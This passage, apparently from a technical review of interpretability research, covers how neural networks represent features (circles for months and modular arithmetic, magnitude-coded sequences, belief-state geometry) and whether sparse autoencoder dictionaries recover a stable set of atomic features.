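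$$\hat f_i = \mathrm{ReLU}\Big(\lVert w_i\rVert^2 f_i + \sum_{j\neq i}\langle w_i,w_j\rangle f_j + b_i\Big).$$

The first term is the word's own signal, and the sum is interference from other words. Interference between correlated words can be useful, although in the 2022 account it is noise for the ReLU to filter out. Suppose two words always appear together and share one dimension, with $w_1 = w_2 = 1/\sqrt{2}$. When they appear, each word's output is half its own signal plus half the other's, which adds up to exactly 1. More generally, if all the variation in the data fits into $m$ dimensions, the best solution for a linear network makes the interference on word $i$ equal to $(1-\lVert w_i\rVert^2)f_i$, with both measured from their averages. This is the part of the signal missing from the first term.

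The word "Beatles" shows both effects. The network recovered almost nothing when given this word alone, but in real passages its reconstruction had an $R^2$ above 0.5 (the share of the variance explained, where 1 is perfect and 0 is no better than guessing the average). Interference from related words improved the reconstruction in 81 per cent of the test passages containing "Beatles". In passages with similar words but no "Beatles", the ReLU and a negative bias suppressed the false signal.

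The circle of months comes from the same mechanism. In a network with 1,000 dimensions, none of the twelve month directions was perpendicular to the others, yet a linear decoder with no ReLU recovered which months were present with an $R^2$ of 0.98. "Christmas" lay near "December", so a mention of December helped to reconstruct "Christmas", while the contributions of all twelve months together almost cancelled. Principal component analysis, which finds the directions along which data vary most, gave the same ring when applied to the raw word records without a network.

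How visible such a ring is depends on how many dimensions the network has. Prieto and colleagues made an artificial data set of twelve features with cyclic correlations and varied only the number of dimensions in the network. With fewer than six dimensions, the ReLU network arranged the features in a circle. With six to ten it used opposite pairs, and with twelve it gave each feature its own perpendicular direction. Weight decay, a penalty on large weights that is common in language model training, also favours shared structure. Filtering out interference takes a total squared weight of about one per feature, while projecting all the features onto $m$ shared dimensions takes a total of only $m$. Even so, shared structure did not dominate in a network with 800 dimensions, where a linear decoder was enough for the 522 most frequent words, by a threshold of 0.5, but another 4,073 needed a nonlinear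 one.

Why the months form a circle rather than some other shape is a question for Karkada, Korchinski and colleagues (2026), in *Symmetry in language statistics shapes the geometry of model representations*. They studied word embeddings, which give each word one vector learned from how often words occur near one another. Suppose that how often two months co-occur, allowing for how common each is, depends only on the time between them. In the twelve-by-twelve table of these values, each row is then the row above shifted by one place. The principal components of such a table are always waves, so month $k$ has an embedding proportional to

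$$\left(a_1\cos\tfrac{2\pi k}{12},\ a_1\sin\tfrac{2\pi k}{12},\ a_2\cos\tfrac{4\pi k}{12},\ a_2\sin\tfrac{4\pi k}{12},\ \dots\right).$$

If co-occurrence falls steadily with time, $a_1$ is the largest coefficient. The first two components form a circle, and later components add ripples. The predicted shapes also match circles found in large language models. *Group-Invariant Statistics Determine Embedding Geometry* (2026) extends the argument to other symmetries, including one among musical chords that produces the circle of fifths.

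The circle of months survived even when Karkada and colleagues deleted every co-occurrence of two months from the Wikipedia statistics. Words such as "ski" occur more often with "December" than with "August", and enough such seasonal words restore the order of the months. The number words from "one" to "seventeen" could not restore it. In this explanation, the continuous variable is the time of year in the world that the text describes, and a network can acquire a circle from it without computing a date.

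### Circles that a network computes with

Other circles appear when nothing in the data is correlated. Prieto and colleagues explain them by distinguishing presence-coding from value-coding. A presence code only marks whether a discrete property holds, so "March" need not be near "April", and any ring among such codes comes from correlations and a shortage of dimensions. A value code holds a number. Plotting two value codes against each other gives a map if they are coordinates, or a circle if they are the sine and cosine of an angle, however many dimensions the network has.

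They trained two networks to test the idea. One added whole numbers modulo 113, where counting returns to 0 after 112, so 100 + 20 = 7. The other was the network that gives the relative position of two American cities. No pair of numbers or cities appeared more than once in the data, so there were no correlations to copy, but the expected structures still formed. A linear readout fitted to some of the cities predicted the coordinates of the rest with an $R^2$ of 0.98.

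The researchers then removed parts of the embeddings, the vectors that stand for each number or city, by replacing each part with its average. The table gives the networks' accuracy on test pairs, with the loss (the quantity that training minimises) in brackets.

| What was left of the embeddings | City directions | Addition modulo 113 |
|---|---|---|
| Everything | 97.94% (0.054) | 100.00% (0.0001) |
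| Only the value-coding subspace | 93.16% (0.288) | 93.99% (0.165) |
| Everything except that subspace | 22.43% (6.394) | 3.11% (11.746) |

The value-coding subspace makes up less than a tenth of the dimensions but carries most of the information the networks use. It does not carry all of it, since the loss on city directions rises fivefold when the other dimensions are removed. The networks had not seen the test pairs in training, so they cannot have looked up a stored answer for each pair. But the ablations do not show how the later layers would treat a point halfway between two whole numbers. Testing that would require an experiment like the one with averaged weekdays, which gives the network an activation that no ordinary input produces.

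The months and the numbers modulo 113 both form circles when plotted, but for different reasons. The ring of months consists of twelve yes-or-no features, while the addition network computes with the sine and cosine. A circle in a plot therefore does not show that a model uses a continuous variable. Prieto and colleagues suggest checking whether the items on the ring also occur together in the data, which works when the experimenter controls the data. In ordinary text, the months occur together in seasonal order, but people also count forwards and backwards through them, so both explanations could be true of the same circle.

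Even a circle that a network certainly uses leaves its algorithm open. *The Clock and the Pizza* (2023) described two ways to do modular addition from the same circular embeddings. The Clock algorithm multiplies the sines and cosines of the two inputs to obtain the angle of $a+b$. The Pizza algorithm averages the two points, which lands inside the circle:

$$\tfrac12(E_a+E_b) = \cos\tfrac{k(a-b)}{2}\left(\cos\tfrac{k(a+b)}{2},\ \sin\tfrac{k(a+b)}{2}\right).$$

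Here $E_a$ and $E_b$ are the embeddings, and $k$ sets how many times the numbers wind around the circle. The average lies on the line at half the required angle, and the MLP doubles that angle. As *Modular addition without black-boxes* (2024) sets out, the score for a candidate answer $c$ is then

$$\left|\cos\tfrac{k(a-b)}{2}\right|\cos\big(k(a+b-c)\big).$$

The correct answer gets the highest score, but all the scores shrink towards zero when $a$ and $b$ are nearly opposite on the circle. A network can compensate by using several values of $k$, because numbers that are opposite on one circle are usually not opposite on another.

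The difference between the two algorithms later proved smaller than it had seemed. In *On the geometry and topology of representations*, Moisescu-Pareja, McCracken and colleagues (2025) reanalysed the published networks, grouping all the neurons that used the same $k$. Two dimensions explained more than 99 per cent of the variance in both the "clock" and the "pizza" network, and both showed the filled disc expected from the Pizza algorithm. A network that received the two embeddings side by side instead of mixed formed a torus, the surface of a ring doughnut, in four dimensions. Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues concluded that the Clock algorithm is possible in theory but does not arise naturally in practice. *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks* (2025) gives an account that sounds much more discrete. Groups of neurons respond to numbers at roughly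 regular intervals, for example about every fourth one, and the network combines several such approximate remainders to find the answer. Researchers therefore had to revise their account of what the network does with the circles, even though they had known about the circles throughout.

### Sequences stored by magnitude

A recurrent network reads a sequence one item at a time and keeps everything it will need later in a single vector. In *Recurrent Neural Networks Learn to Store and Generate Sequences using Non-Linear Representations* (2024), Csordás, Manning and colleagues trained gated recurrent units (GRUs), a common type of recurrent network, to repeat up to nine random symbols from an alphabet of 30. Networks of every size tested learned the task, and even the smallest, with a 48-entry vector, repeated 95 per cent of sequences perfectly.

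The researchers expected each position in the sequence to have its own subspace. They trained a procedure to find these subspaces, then replaced the contents of some of them with contents from another sequence. They checked whether the network repeated the original sequence with exactly the corresponding symbols changed. It did so every time with 1,024 entries and never with 48 or 64. Looking for subspaces that store pairs of neighbouring symbols did not improve the results for the small networks.

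They had learned to store position as size. The final vector is approximately

$$h \approx \sum_j s_j\, e(i_j),$$

where $e(i_j)$ is the direction for the symbol in position $j$, and the scales $s_j$ shrink quickly from each position to the next. With scales of 1, 0.1 and 0.01, for instance, the sequence "b, a, d" becomes $e(b) + 0.1\,e(a) + 0.01\,e(d)$. The output layer detects the largest component and produces "b". The network receives "b" as its next input and removes it from the vector, which leaves "a" as the largest component. Csordás and colleagues compare this to peeling an onion. When they changed a symbol by subtracting its direction and adding another at the scale for its position, the network with 64 entries gave the intended sequence 87 per cent of the time. Linear probes and ordinary multilayer ones, which had to read the whole sequence at once, could not decode the vector.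 Probes that removed one symbol at a time could.

This representation is a counterexample to the strong linear hypothesis, although the vector is still a sum of directions. A dictionary could contain a perfect atom for every symbol, but the sizes of the coefficients encode the symbols' order. Under the linear hypothesis, those sizes should encode only how intensely each feature is present. The example of Oslo at half intensity and Cairo at full intensity raises the same problem, which here occurs in a trained network. If a symbol appears twice, its two scales add.

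It is less clear how far the example extends, because the experiments covered only GRUs and the magnitude code gives access to the symbols only in order. Changing symbols by magnitude also worked at least 89 per cent of the time in the larger networks, including those with a separate subspace for each position, so success with this intervention does not by itself show which code a network uses. The failure of the subspace test in the small networks is stronger evidence. Csordás and colleagues suspect that transformers could learn something similar, because they too must store a lot in a limited space. However, a transformer keeps a separate vector for every token and has less need to store a whole sequence in one. *A Survey on the Linear Representation Hypothesis* (2026) still lists the result under GRUs, while its transformer counterexamples include the circle of weekdays.

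### Beliefs about hidden states

Transformers provide a different kind of case when the data come from a hidden Markov model. This is a process that moves at random between states nobody can see and produces a token at each move. A simple one cycles through three states, producing a 0, then a 1, then a random digit. Someone who starts watching at an unknown moment can only assign probabilities to the three states. This set of probabilities is called the observer's belief state, written as a row vector $\eta$, and each new token $x$ changes it by Bayes' rule:

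$$\eta' = \frac{\eta\, T^{(x)}}{\eta\, T^{(x)}\mathbf{1}}.$$

The matrix $T^{(x)}$ holds the probabilities of producing $x$ while moving from one state to another, and dividing makes the new probabilities add up to 1.

At the start, each state has probability 1/3. If the first token is 1, the random digit comes next with probability 2/3 and the fixed 0 with probability 1/3. If the second token is 0, the fixed 0 and the fixed 1 are equally likely to come next, so the next token has even odds of being 0 or 1, as it did at the start. But the two belief states lead to different predictions if that token is 0. An observer who had already seen "10" then knows that a 1 must follow, while an observer who has seen only that 0 gives a 1 probability 2/3. A good predictor should therefore keep track of more than the odds for the next token.

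*Transformers Represent Belief State Geometry in their Residual Stream* (Shai, Marzen and colleagues, 2024) tested whether transformers represent belief states, using a process called Mess3 as its main example. Mess3 has three hidden states and three tokens. Each belief state assigns a probability to each hidden state, so it can be plotted as a point in a triangle whose corners represent certainty about one state. The possible belief states form a fractal. The researchers trained a transformer only to predict the next token, then fitted a linear map from its 64-dimensional residual stream to the correct belief states. The fractal appeared in a plane within the residual stream. When they fitted the map to only 20 per cent of the data, the fractal also appeared in the other 80 per cent. When they shuffled which belief state went with which input, the fitted points collapsed to the middle of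 the triangle, so the fractal was not simply an artefact of the regression.

A second process had 36 belief states, many of which shared the same next-token probabilities. Distances between the transformer's activations matched distances between belief states ($R^2$ of 0.95) much better than they matched differences in next-token probabilities (0.31). No single layer's residual stream contained the whole geometry, and the researchers found it only by joining the activations of all the layers.

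This geometry is linear in the sense that a linear map recovers the probabilities. Each activation is a weighted mixture of the three corners. Most mixtures involve all three, so the geometry is not sparse, and a sparse autoencoder, which is designed to find rarely active atoms, would be poorly suited to it. The example combines both sides of the wider dispute, because the hidden states are discrete but the transformer's uncertainty about them varies continuously. Shai and colleagues mention a transformer with hand-chosen weights that solves the second task perfectly without representing the belief states linearly, so the task does not require linearity. Their experiments showed that the geometry is present but not how the transformer updates it. *Constrained belief updates explain geometric structures in transformer representations* (2025) later described an algorithm that attention uses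 to do this.

A full belief state becomes very large when several hidden processes run at once. Five processes with three dimensions each have $3^5 = 243$ joint dimensions, and probabilities over them vary in 242. Tracking each process separately takes only two dimensions per process, or ten in total. In *Transformers learn factored representations*, Shai, Amdahl-Culleton and colleagues (2026) trained transformers on five such processes, with one token for each combination of their outputs. Nothing in the data marked the tokens as combinations. After training, 11 dimensions explained 95 per cent of the variance, where the joint representation would have needed 135. Each process had its own plane, nearly perpendicular to the others. Wider networks with plenty of room for the joint representation gave similar results.

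The transformers represented the processes separately even when this made predictions worse. In one set of experiments, the researchers replaced some of the tokens with random ones, which made the correct beliefs about different processes depend on one another. The activations still shrank to about ten dimensions within a few hundred training steps, and only later expanded to represent this dependence.

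These results fit the additive model, in which an activation is a sum of points on separate manifolds, except that here every manifold contributes to every activation. They count against one assumption that motivates sparse autoencoders, that all features would be perpendicular if the space had enough dimensions. Within each plane, contexts with similar predictions have similar directions, and adding dimensions would not make those directions perpendicular.

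### How far the results carry over

The most realistic of these experiments hid a known variable in ordinary-looking text. Jerpelea (2026), in *Planting a Latent Variable in Natural-Looking Text*, had Gemma 2 write 400,000 short documents while steering it along one of eight unrelated sparse autoencoder directions. The active direction usually stayed the same from token to token but sometimes moved to a neighbour on a ring of eight. A 110-million-parameter transformer trained from scratch on this text partly tracked the hidden state. A linear readout matched the ideal belief with an $R^2$ of 0.49. A control transformer reached 0.41 on the same documents, although its training text had jumped between the eight states in no particular order, so most of the match did not depend on having learned the ring.

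The average activations for the eight states also formed a ring in the correct order, but Jerpelea showed that this plot was partly an artefact. Just after a switch, activations may still carry traces of the previous state, which is always a neighbour, and this brings the averages of neighbouring states closer together. When only tokens before the first switch were used, the ring disappeared from the two main components. A direct search for a circle then found one that explained 38 per cent of the variance among the averages. Of the 2,520 possible orders of the eight states, the true one fitted best, while in the control transformers it ranked far lower. Jerpelea's transformer had therefore learned the ring.

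Small networks can show that a kind of code is possible, but not how common it is in large ones. The shape of a code can change with the size of the network, as the twelve cyclic features and the repeated sequences both show. A language model has far more dimensions than these networks, but also far more to store. The bag-of-words network ignores word order and only has to list the months, not compute with them. The belief-state experiments of 2024 used processes with three to five hidden states and vocabularies of two or three tokens. For natural language, Shai and colleagues expect the full belief state to have more dimensions than the residual stream, so a model could hold it only in compressed form. Nobody can compute the correct belief states for such a model and compare them with its activations. *Finding Belief Geometries with Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) therefore looks for triangles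 and their higher-dimensional equivalents in pretrained models without knowing the hidden states, and must then test whether each one is a real mixture or just several atoms tiling a surface.

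## Whether sparse dictionaries recover a fixed set of features

If a language model builds its activations from a fixed list of atoms, sparse autoencoders trained separately on the same activations should learn much the same dictionary. Researchers can't check a dictionary against the true list, so the closest substitute is to compare dictionaries with one another. But two dictionaries could agree because their training has the same bias, or disagree because training missed some atoms. Below, "entry" means a direction in a trained dictionary, whether or not it matches one of the model's atoms.

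### Same data, different seeds

Paulo and Belrose (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, trained two SAEs that differed only in their random seed, which sets the initial weights. Each had 32,768 entries and was trained on the output of the same MLP in Pythia 160M, a small language model, using the same eight billion tokens in the same order. Since entries have no natural order, an algorithm matched them one-to-one across the two dictionaries to maximize average cosine similarity (1 for identical directions, 0 for perpendicular ones). Every entry has one direction for detecting a feature and another for writing it, so they ran the matching once for each kind of direction. They counted an entry as shared if it had the same partner both times, with a similarity of at least 0.7.

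The two dictionaries shared only 42 per cent of their entries. For dictionaries of 131,000 entries trained on Llama 3 8B, the figure was 30 per cent. Across nine seeds, about 35 per cent of the entries in a typical dictionary had no counterpart in any of the other eight dictionaries. Many of the unmatched entries made sense to people. One responded to abbreviated country names in citations of US Supreme Court cases, and its description did well in an automatic test. The entry paired with it in the other dictionary responded to fragments of words, often in languages other than English. A single dictionary therefore misses features that a researcher would accept as genuine.

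The overlap between seeds rose with longer training but fell as dictionaries grew, which counts against the idea that a large enough dictionary will settle on the true list of features. Dictionaries trained with the usual penalty on the sum of the coefficients also agreed more than TopK dictionaries, which keep the $k$ largest coefficients and set the rest to zero. Earlier studies of GPT-2 used smaller dictionaries of the penalised type and found that different seeds shared more than 90 per cent of entries.

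More training data helps dictionaries recover the same entries, but the usual measures of quality do not show how much. Ghosh, Mathai and colleagues (2026), in *Diminishing Returns of Data in Sparse Autoencoders*, compared dictionaries for Gemma 2 2B, a small Google model, with a reference dictionary trained on 500 million tokens. With 5 million tokens, 2 per cent of entries strictly matched the reference, and with 50 million, 29 per cent did. Yet the dictionary trained on 5 million tokens preserved the model's predictions nearly as well as the reference did. In several settings, a language model could describe the entries better when the dictionary was trained on less data. A dictionary can therefore reconstruct well and have readable entries even when almost none of them strictly match the reference.

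Some of this disagreement may be only about how to divide up regions that all the dictionaries find. *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces* (2026) tested this idea on artificial data with 100 features, of which 80 had directions of their own and 20 lay in a single plane. Training recovered the 80 almost perfectly with every seed, but entries for the other 20 reappeared only about a quarter of the time. A plane has no preferred axes, so many sets of directions describe its contents about equally well, and the seed affects which set training finds. The unstable entries of real SAEs also cluster in small subspaces that recur, according to a summary by Ghosh and colleagues, and these entries contribute little to reconstruction.

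### Splitting, absorption and composition

Changing the size of a dictionary alters its entries more systematically. A broad entry in a small dictionary often splits into narrower ones in a larger dictionary. For example, an entry for text in base64, which represents computer data as letters and digits, split into separate entries for letters, digits and encoded ordinary text. Splitting need not be a problem if the narrower entries together cover everything the broad one did.

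Absorption leaves a dictionary entry that seems to have a clear meaning but fails on arbitrary cases. In *A is for Absorption*, Chanin, Wilken-Smith and colleagues (2024) found an entry in a dictionary for Gemma 2 2B that responds to most tokens beginning with S but not to "short". Another entry, which responds to variants of the word "short", supplies the missing information. Its direction is only about a fifth as similar to the "starts with S" direction as the main entry's is, but it is about five times as active on that token, so it contributes a similar amount. Deleting this second entry harmed the model's ability to name the first letter of "short" far more than deleting any other. The harm disappeared when the researchers first removed the "starts with S" part of the entry's direction.

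Chanin and colleagues then reproduced absorption in artificial data with four known features at right angles. When the features occurred independently, an SAE with four entries recovered all of them. When feature 1 could occur only together with feature 0, the entry for feature 0 stopped responding whenever feature 1 was present, and the entry for feature 1 became the sum of both directions. As with the red circle, the sparsity penalty is lower for one combined entry than for two. Absorption also occurred in every language-model SAE they tested, including hundreds of published ones. A researcher who relied on a single entry to detect deception could therefore miss some kinds of deception without warning. However, absorption occurred even though the artificial data consisted of sparse atoms, so it is evidence against SAEs as a way of finding atoms, not against the existence of atoms.

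In *Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis*, Leask, Bussmann and colleagues (2025) asked whether any dictionary size gives a canonical set of units, meaning one that is unique, complete and impossible to break down further. To test completeness, they took SAEs for GPT-2's residual stream with between 768 and 98,304 entries and moved entries from larger dictionaries into smaller ones. An added entry that improved the reconstruction carried information the smaller dictionary lacked, while one that made it worse duplicated information already there. Entries whose similarity to everything in the smaller dictionary was below 0.7 tended to improve the reconstruction, so the smaller dictionaries were incomplete. Some of the redundant entries resembled several entries in the smaller dictionary, which suggested that they were compounds.

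Leask and colleagues trained a second SAE on the directions of the first to break such compounds down. Their second SAE split an entry for Einstein into "scientist", "Germany" and "famous person", among others. They concluded that the choice of dictionary size is subjective, but remained unsure whether canonical units exist. The split does not rule out a single atom for Einstein in the model, because that atom could overlap with atoms for science and Germany. Prieto and colleagues found such overlap in networks they trained on word co-occurrence, where words that appear together had overlapping directions even though each word was a separate feature.

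### Dense entries and what reconstruction leaves out

SAEs are meant to find features that are rarely active, but they also produce dense entries, which are active on 10 to 50 per cent of tokens. In *Dense SAE Latents Are Features, Not Bugs*, Sun, Stolfo and colleagues (2025) showed that these entries reflect directions in the residual stream that are in use much of the time, rather than accidents of training. They removed the subspace spanned by the dense entries from the activations of a late layer of Gemma 2 2B and trained a new SAE on what remained. The new SAE had far fewer dense entries. Removing the subspace spanned by an equal number of ordinary entries had no such effect.

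Most of the densest entries come in pairs that point in nearly opposite directions. SAE coefficients cannot be negative, so a quantity that can be positive or negative needs two entries. Some pairs track how far a token is from the start of its sentence, paragraph or text, and one tracks how spread out the model's predictions are. These look more like value codes than presence codes. Other pairs have no fixed meaning. One seemed to separate facts about casinos from the search for a buyer in one text, and healthcare from a press conference in another. Steering along such a pair moved the model's writing towards the topic associated with that direction in the text. When a language model judged the results against examples from the same text, it found 2 to 5 per cent of them unclear, compared with 53 to 80 per cent when the examples came from other texts. A direction can therefore affect the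 output without having the single, context-free meaning that monosemanticity requires.

Every dictionary also leaves something out. To measure how much this matters, researchers replace the model's activations with the SAE's reconstruction and see how much worse it predicts the next token. They usually report

$$\text{loss recovered} = \frac{L_{\text{zero}} - L_{\text{SAE}}}{L_{\text{zero}} - L_{\text{model}}},$$

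where $L$ is the prediction error of the model with the activations set to zero, with the reconstruction in their place, or left alone. This score can look better than it is, because setting activations to zero is so destructive. Suppose that the three errors are 12, 2.3 and 2. The SAE then recovers 97 per cent of the loss, but the error has still risen by 0.3, which means that the model typically gives the correct next token about a quarter less probability than before.

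SAE reconstructions are also incomplete. In *Do Sparse Autoencoders Capture Concept Manifolds?*, Bhalla, Fel and colleagues (2026) trained 25 SAEs of standard kinds on the residual stream of Llama 3.1 8B, and all but one left between 11 and 16 per cent of the variance unexplained. Even if the dictionary entries were perfectly stable, they would not account for that variance.

### A theory in which atoms are unique

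The instability of SAEs had become conventional wisdom by the time that Peng, Kleinberg and Garg (2026), in *A Testable Theory of Atomic Features*, argued that it is what one should expect if atoms exist. The same three researchers had earlier worked out how many features a residual stream can hold. Their theory starts from one postulate, that a model's representation of an input $x$ is exactly

$$f(x) = \sum_{i=1}^{M} z_i(x)\,a_i = A\,z(x),$$

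where the $M$ atoms $a_i$ have length 1, the strengths $z_i(x)$ are never negative, and at most $K$ of them are above zero on any input. The atoms must also satisfy

$$\lVert Av\rVert_2 \ge \gamma\,\lVert v\rVert_2$$

for some fixed $\gamma > 0$ and every list of coefficients $v$ with at most $2K$ non-zero entries. The difference between two lists of $K$ strengths has at most $2K$ non-zero entries, so this condition guarantees that different lists produce different activations. It also rules out cases like the 20 features in one plane. Any three directions in a plane have a combination that cancels to zero, which breaks the condition if $K$ is at least 2.

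Peng and colleagues proved from this postulate that the atoms are unique: no other dictionary that meets the same condition can describe every activation exactly with fewer than $K$ entries per input. Any exact dictionary with fewer than $M$ entries must use at least $2K$ of them on some inputs. Their example is a person who always sees a tree beside a pavement and invents one word for the pair. The word saves effort until the person sees a tree on its own and needs two words to describe it, the new one and another meaning "without the pavement".

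The theorem is consistent with the coloured-shapes example, where nine combined entries were sparser than six separate ones, because every colour and shape there had the same strength. If the strengths of "red" and "circle" vary independently, red circles fill part of a plane, and one direction cannot reproduce them all. The theorem requires such independent variation for every possible combination of $K$ atoms. Real text is unlikely to contain it, since some features exclude one another and others, such as "poodle" and "dog", always occur together.

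Actual dictionaries are too small and reconstruct only approximately, so the theory needs a result about them too. Let $p_i$ be the share of inputs on which atom $i$ is active. For a dictionary with $m$ entries, add up these shares for all atoms outside the $m$ most common, and call the total $T(m)$. Under what the researchers call the recovery principle, the dictionary contains a close match for every atom with

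$$p_i \ge C\,T(m),$$

where the constant $C$ does not depend on $m$ or $M$. The dictionary must allow $K$ active entries and have an error within a constant factor of the best possible, and no two atoms may always occur together. As dictionaries grow, they should therefore recover more and more of the list, starting with the most common atoms. The guarantee is weak. If the share of the $i$-th most common atom falls in proportion to $1/i^2$, the number of guaranteed atoms grows only with the square root of $m$, so a dictionary 100 times as large guarantees 10 times as many. In simulations, SAEs recovered many more.

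Absorption needs separate treatment because a parent feature such as "pet" is always present when its child "dog" is. For a parent $i$, a child $j$ and any number $\lambda$,

$$z_i a_i + z_j a_j = (z_i + \lambda z_j)\,a_i + z_j\,(a_j - \lambda a_i).$$

Setting $\lambda = -1$ gives the parent's entry the coefficient $z_i - z_j$ and turns the child's direction into $a_j + a_i$. In the artificial data of Chanin and colleagues, every active feature had strength 1, so the parent's coefficient was zero whenever the child was present, which is absorption. Peng and colleagues assume that the child is sometimes stronger than the parent. A negative $\lambda$ could then make the parent's coefficient negative, which an SAE does not allow. Under this assumption, they prove that large dictionaries recover entries that respond to the parent and to each child, although the directions may differ from the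 true ones. Whether absorption goes away in large dictionaries therefore depends on how the strengths of parents and children vary in real activations.

### Testing the atomic theory

The theory predicts that many atoms in a small dictionary will reappear in every larger one. It also predicts that dictionaries trained on different texts will share the atoms that occur often in both sets of texts, and that a broad feature that disappears as dictionaries grow will return once they are large enough.

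Peng and colleagues tested these predictions on two text-embedding models, Gemini Embedding 2 (3,072 dimensions) and Llama-Embed-Nemotron-8B (4,096 dimensions). They turned about 90 million texts into vectors, then trained TopK SAEs on the vectors with 512 to 131,072 entries, doubling the size each time. They counted two entries as a match if their cosine similarity was at least 0.7. The table shows how many entries at three sizes had a match in every larger dictionary, and how many had a match in a dictionary of the same size trained with another seed. They ran the seed test only on Gemini.

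| Entries | Match with another seed (Gemini) | Match in every larger dictionary (Gemini) | Match in every larger dictionary (Nemotron) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 512 | 91.8% | 59.2% | 50.6% |
| 4,096 | 87.0% | 72.6% | 69.4% |
| 32,768 | 54.5% | 48.5% | 38.9% |

The share of matching entries is lowest at the largest size, but for Gemini the number of persistent entries rises from 303 to 15,881, as the theory predicts. Persistent entries also tend to be the more common ones, especially in large dictionaries. At 32,768 entries, agreement between seeds is not far above the 42 per cent that Paulo and Belrose found at that size with a stricter test and a different kind of model. The two papers therefore conflict less than their titles suggest. Small dictionaries are fairly stable, and large ones have a stable core with many entries that vary.

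To test the second prediction, the researchers trained dictionaries with 16,384 entries on five collections of text, including one built from Wikipedia and one that excluded it. Pairs of dictionaries shared between 26 and 59 per cent of their entries. The principal components of the same collections shared at most 15 per cent, and usually about 1 per cent, so similarity between the collections does not explain the overlap on its own.

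The third prediction held on average. The researchers checked whether single entries could pick out words by their first letters, cities by country and continent, and species by their place in the tree of life. At every level of these hierarchies, the best results came from dictionaries with 65,536 or 131,072 entries. For the letter A, a broad feature disappeared and then returned as the dictionaries grew. With 512 entries, one entry caught 88 to 100 per cent of the test words beginning with each of "ah", "ab", "ap" and "as". With 2,048, the best entry for A still caught every "ah" word but only 24 to 39 per cent of the words in the other groups. With 131,072, it caught at least 93 per cent of each group.

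Peng and colleagues explain the dip with "molecules", their term for entries that blend several atoms. If a dictionary has only one entry to cover pets, cats and dogs, the best choice is mostly "pet" with a little of each animal. With two entries, the best choices are "pet plus cat" and "pet plus dog", so no single entry responds to all pets. With three, each atom can have its own entry. In the dictionary with 2,048 entries, the "ab" direction was indeed a mixture of the largest dictionary's directions for "ab" and for A. However, the dip vanished when the small dictionaries could use 128 entries per text, as the largest ones did. Most of the splitting may therefore have come from too few active entries rather than too few entries in total.

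These results show more stability than most researchers expected, but they do not show that every entry is an atom or will become one. In the researchers' simulation with independent atoms and the right number of active entries, about 94 to 96 per cent of entries persisted, judged by when they were active, with a threshold of 0.8. For the real embeddings, 60 to 66 per cent persisted at 4,096 entries, even with a looser threshold of 0.7. The gap could arise because the sparsity was set wrongly or because the activations do not consist entirely of atoms.

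It is also unclear whether the stable entries reflect the models or the texts. *A Theory of Atomic Features and Four Testable Predictions* treats features that recur across embedding models as further support for the theory. At the largest dictionary size, about 27,000 of the 131,072 Gemini entries could be paired with a Nemotron entry whose activity on the same texts correlated with theirs at 0.5 or above, and about 11,000 at 0.7 or above. The 27,000 included entries for trade tariffs, mechanical bearings and half-angle identities in trigonometry. Such matches could arise because both models learned the same units, or because text about tariffs forms a distinct cluster that any method looking for clusters would find. Training dictionaries on versions of the models with random weights would be a useful control.

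The largest limitation is that the results come from embedding models, which turn a whole text into one vector for comparing and searching texts. In the middle layers of a generative model, each token has its own vector, and later layers compute with it. Smith's definition required each atom to have its own function in the network, which stability in an embedding cannot show. Peng and colleagues call residual streams a natural next place to test the theory.

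### Manifolds in pieces

Bhalla and colleagues worked on a residual stream and gave a different explanation for the instability. They start from the additive model, in which an activation is a sum of points on several manifolds. An SAE can represent such a manifold in a compact way, which they call capture. If the manifold lies in a flat space of $k$ dimensions, a fixed group $S$ of at most $k$ entries must reconstruct every point $x$ on it:

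$$\Big\lVert x - \sum_{i\in S} z_i(x)\,d_i \Big\rVert \le \varepsilon .$$

Here $d_i$ is the direction of entry $i$, and $\varepsilon$ is a small tolerance. A circle would need two entries, one for each axis. (Coefficients cannot be negative, so the SAE must also either shift the circle with its constant term or use a pair of opposite entries for each axis.)

An SAE can instead tile the manifold with entries that each respond to one stretch of it. In shattering, the stretches hardly overlap, and few entries are active at any point. In dilution, several redundant entries are active at every point, and the active group changes gradually along the manifold. Both kinds of dictionary can reconstruct the manifold accurately, but no single entry in either reveals what the manifold represents.

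To see when each case occurs, the researchers built artificial data from 48 known manifolds, including circles, spheres, spirals and Möbius strips, in a space of 128 dimensions. Each data point was the sum of points on four of them. They trained SAEs with 512 entries and allowed between 3 and 25 to be active at once. The SAEs captured the manifolds best with about four active entries. Using fewer shattered the manifolds, and using many more diluted them.

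The SAEs for Llama 3.1 8B had 32,768 or 65,536 entries and came in five common designs. For colours, temperatures, ages, dates and other graded concepts, Bhalla and colleagues selected entries one at a time to best reconstruct each manifold. The reconstruction kept improving well beyond the number of entries that capture would need, so they placed these SAEs in the dilution regime. On the manifold of years, many entries responded to a particular last digit, so they were active every ten years, while others indicated the decade. This pattern is more complex than a division into consecutive stretches, and it also resembles what a discrete account would predict, with one set of atoms for final digits and another for decades.

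If a manifold is spread over many entries, researchers need a way to find the ones that belong together. Similar directions are a poor guide, because the axes of a circle are perpendicular and so are entries for distant stretches of it. The researchers looked instead at which entries are active together. They set $s_i = 1$ if entry $i$ is active and $-1$ if it is not, then fitted the Ising model, which physicists developed to describe magnets:

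$$\log p(s) = c + \sum_i h_i s_i + \sum_{i<j} s_i\,J_{ij}\,s_j .$$

Here $p(s)$ is the probability of a pattern of active and inactive entries, and the constant $c$ makes the probabilities of all patterns sum to 1. The number $h_i$ accounts for how often entry $i$ is active overall. The coupling $J_{ij}$ measures whether entries $i$ and $j$ tend to be active together or to exclude each other once the model has accounted for the other entries. Within a group, capture should give positive couplings, shattering should give negative ones, and dilution should give a mixture.

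With three entries each for colours, days and temperatures, the couplings separated the groups clearly. A simpler measure of how often one entry is active when another is also did so, but similarity of direction did not. Applied to a whole dictionary, the method found groups for temperature, colour and political bias, and one nobody had looked for that tracked the uncertainty of scientific measurements. The researchers call such grouping a workaround, because entries that respond to several unrelated things make the couplings less clear.

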